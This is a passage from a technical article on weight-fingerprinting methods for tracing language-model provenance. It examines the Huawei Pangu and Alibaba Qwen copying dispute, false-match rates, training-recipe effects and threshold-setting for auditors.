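Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on July 5. According to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025), the lab denied making the model by further training another company's and said Huawei had developed it independently. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* adds that the lab acknowledged using open-source code for some basic components and said it had followed the licences. Using such code would explain the copyright notice, which is evidence of copied code but not of copied weights. The accusation later disappeared from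 GitHub, although The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* notes that an archived copy remained available.

Yoon and colleagues call the chance of such a match between independent models extremely low, but they give no estimate of it. The later results of Chen and colleagues suggest that it is not so low. When they applied the same measure to their 27 pairs from different developers, 15 scored above 0.7 and five scored higher than Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B:

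| Pair | Correlation of standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 0.956 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B | 0.952 |
| Yi-6B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 0.933 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B | 0.931 |
| Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 0.928 |
| Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B | 0.927 |

This undermines the argument but does not refute the claim. A model that had been upcycled and, by Huawei's account, trained on 13 trillion tokens could well score 0.927, but so could independent models.

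A year later, Zhang and colleagues compared Pangu with six possible sources using exponents averaged over the experts. Qwen2.5-14B was the most similar, at 0.91, followed by two models derived from it, at 0.87 and 0.84. Qwen1.5-14B scored 0.30, Yi-1.5-9B 0.07 and Llama-2-13B 0.04.

The wide gap makes this better evidence than the original correlation, and it is hard to explain if the two models have nothing in common. But Zhang and colleagues treat the disputed claim as fact by describing Pangu as derived from the Qwen2.5-14B family, and they did not test a separately trained model with a recipe similar to Qwen2.5's. If Huawei had closely followed Alibaba's published design and training methods, both fingerprints might be similar even if no weights were copied. The two fingerprints also partly describe the same matrices, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings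 would be.

The weights of both Pangu and Qwen are public, so comparing whole matrices could provide stronger evidence. A method like AWM would be suitable because it does not rely on the token table. HuRef's second measure is harder to apply because the two models use different tokenisers.

### False matches and the training recipe

Zhang and colleagues' own results include a clear false match. The table shows some of their scores for three measures. EvoLLM-JP's developers made it by merging the weights of three other models.

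| Pair | Relation | Exponents | GhostSpec | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and Vicuna v1.5 | fine-tuned | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Llama-2-7B and Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B | further trained | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Llama-2-7B and a copy with half its weights removed | pruned | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| EvoLLM-JP and WizardMath-7B | merged | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| EvoLLM-JP and Abel-7B | merged | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
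| EvoLLM-JP and Shisa-Gamma-7B | merged | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.99 |
| Llama-2-7B and Llama-7B | trained separately | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| Llama-2-7B and OpenLLaMA-7B | trained separately | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| Llama-2-7B and Qwen1.5-7B | trained separately | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.06 |

Llama-7B and Llama-2-7B score 0.92 on exponents, higher than EvoLLM-JP does against any of its parents, so no threshold can accept all three merged pairs and reject this one. GhostSpec has the same problem, scoring all three separately trained pairs in the table at 0.89 or more. GhostSpec looked much better in Wang and colleagues' results, but the unrelated models listed there, such as Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and OPT-6.7B, differ more from Llama-2-7B in design than Llama-7B and OpenLLaMA do.

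The cosine similarity of 0.01 and the permutation test's p-value of 0.98 are evidence against Llama-2-7B being descended from Llama-7B. Reordering the neurons could have hidden a link from both measures, but Zhu and colleagues also used a test that is unaffected by reordering, and it found no sign of a link among their unrelated pairs, which included these two models.

A better explanation is that the fingerprint partly reflects how a developer trains its models. Meta made both Llama models, with similar designs and methods. Zhang and colleagues' findings on how the exponents develop support this explanation. Before training, every matrix of a given kind had nearly the same high exponent. Differences between layers appeared during training and settled into a stable pattern after about 16,000 steps. The pattern therefore comes from training, not directly from the random starting weights. Two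 runs with the same recipe but different starting weights would probably produce similar patterns, even though their units would end up in unrelated orders.

For the energies, the average score in Chen and colleagues' results was 0.31 for models from different developers, 0.48 for Qwen2.5 paired with Qwen3, and 0.65 for models from the same series. Similarity again rose with the amount of shared method, although most of these pairs probably share no weights. Descent still has a large effect of its own, since every pair with a shared base scored at least 0.997.

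Architecture alone does not determine a model's exponents. OpenLLaMA has the same architecture as Llama-7B, but its exponents are much less similar to those of Llama-2-7B. Training data, learning rates or other choices presumably account for the difference. A more direct test would compare the fingerprints of models that differ only in their starting weights. It could start with the one such pair that Zhu and colleagues trained for their own tests.

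### The case for using them anyway

Fingerprints that ignore unit order save computation and storage. An auditor computes a fingerprint once per model and can then compare it with any number of others. Comparing every pair in a collection of 499 models takes 499 fingerprint computations, whereas a method that has to match units separately for each pair would need 124,251 matchings. A SELF fingerprint has 4,096 numbers for a model of any size, while HuRef's cosine measure needs all the weights, or several billion numbers for a typical model.

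SELF's fingerprints also need no input data, which saves time and prevents anyone from cheating by choosing the inputs. Zhang, Xu and Zheng showed that someone can falsely claim another developer's model by choosing the tokens for HuRef's second measure. Their search algorithm found tokens that made Llama-2-7B look similar to the unrelated Qwen1.5-7B. After 100 rounds, the similarity had risen from 28% to 95%, without any change to either model.

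Auditors can also compare models of different depths. Zhang and colleagues matched the layers of Llama-3.2-3B to those of Llama-3.1-8B and found the same four missing layers as Zhu and colleagues. But matching can make unrelated models look more alike, because the algorithm picks the best available fit. After matching, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.89 against its real descendant and 0.77 against the unrelated Qwen2.5-7B.

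### Error rates, reference models and thresholds

Unlike the permutation test, a fingerprint score has no known false alarm rate, so an auditor has to estimate one from models with known histories. These should include separately trained models of about the same size and design as the suspect, preferably some made with the same training code. Showing that Pangu scores higher against Qwen2.5-14B than Llama-2-13B does would not help much, because the serious alternative to copying is that the two developers used similar recipes.

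The number of pairs tested can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Tang and colleagues tested HuRef's second measure on 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs, with a threshold of 0.5. It missed six related pairs and raised no false alarms. But the 672 pairs come from only seven model families, which can be paired in 21 ways. If each pair of families counts as one independent trial, a method with a true false alarm rate of 13% would have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms. Counting only 21 trials is probably too pessimistic, since models within a family differ somewhat, but treating all 672 pairs as independent would be far too optimistic.

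A threshold from one set of models may fail on another. REEF, which compares models' internal activations, also uses a threshold of 0.5, and it wrongly linked all 672 unrelated pairs among the models that Tang and colleagues tested. An auditor should set the threshold on one group of model families before scoring the suspect model, and measure the error rates on different families. If the comparison matches layers, the auditor should match the layers of the reference pairs in the same way.

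Even a low false alarm rate can produce many false accusations when few of the models screened are copies. Suppose an auditor screens 1,000 models, of which 10 descend from a particular base, using a method that finds 97.9% of descendants with a 1% false alarm rate. The auditor would expect about 9.8 correct matches and 9.9 false ones, so about half of the flagged models would not be descendants. False matches also accumulate when an auditor searches for the source of a single model. If that model has no relatives among 100 candidates and each comparison has an independent 1% chance of a false match, the chance of at least one false match is 63%. The method also has to allow the answer "none of these", which the test with eight base models did not.

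It would help if auditors reported how a score ranks among the reference pairs as well as the score itself. For example, a correlation of 0.927 is weaker evidence than it sounds when 5 of 27 pairs from different developers scored higher.
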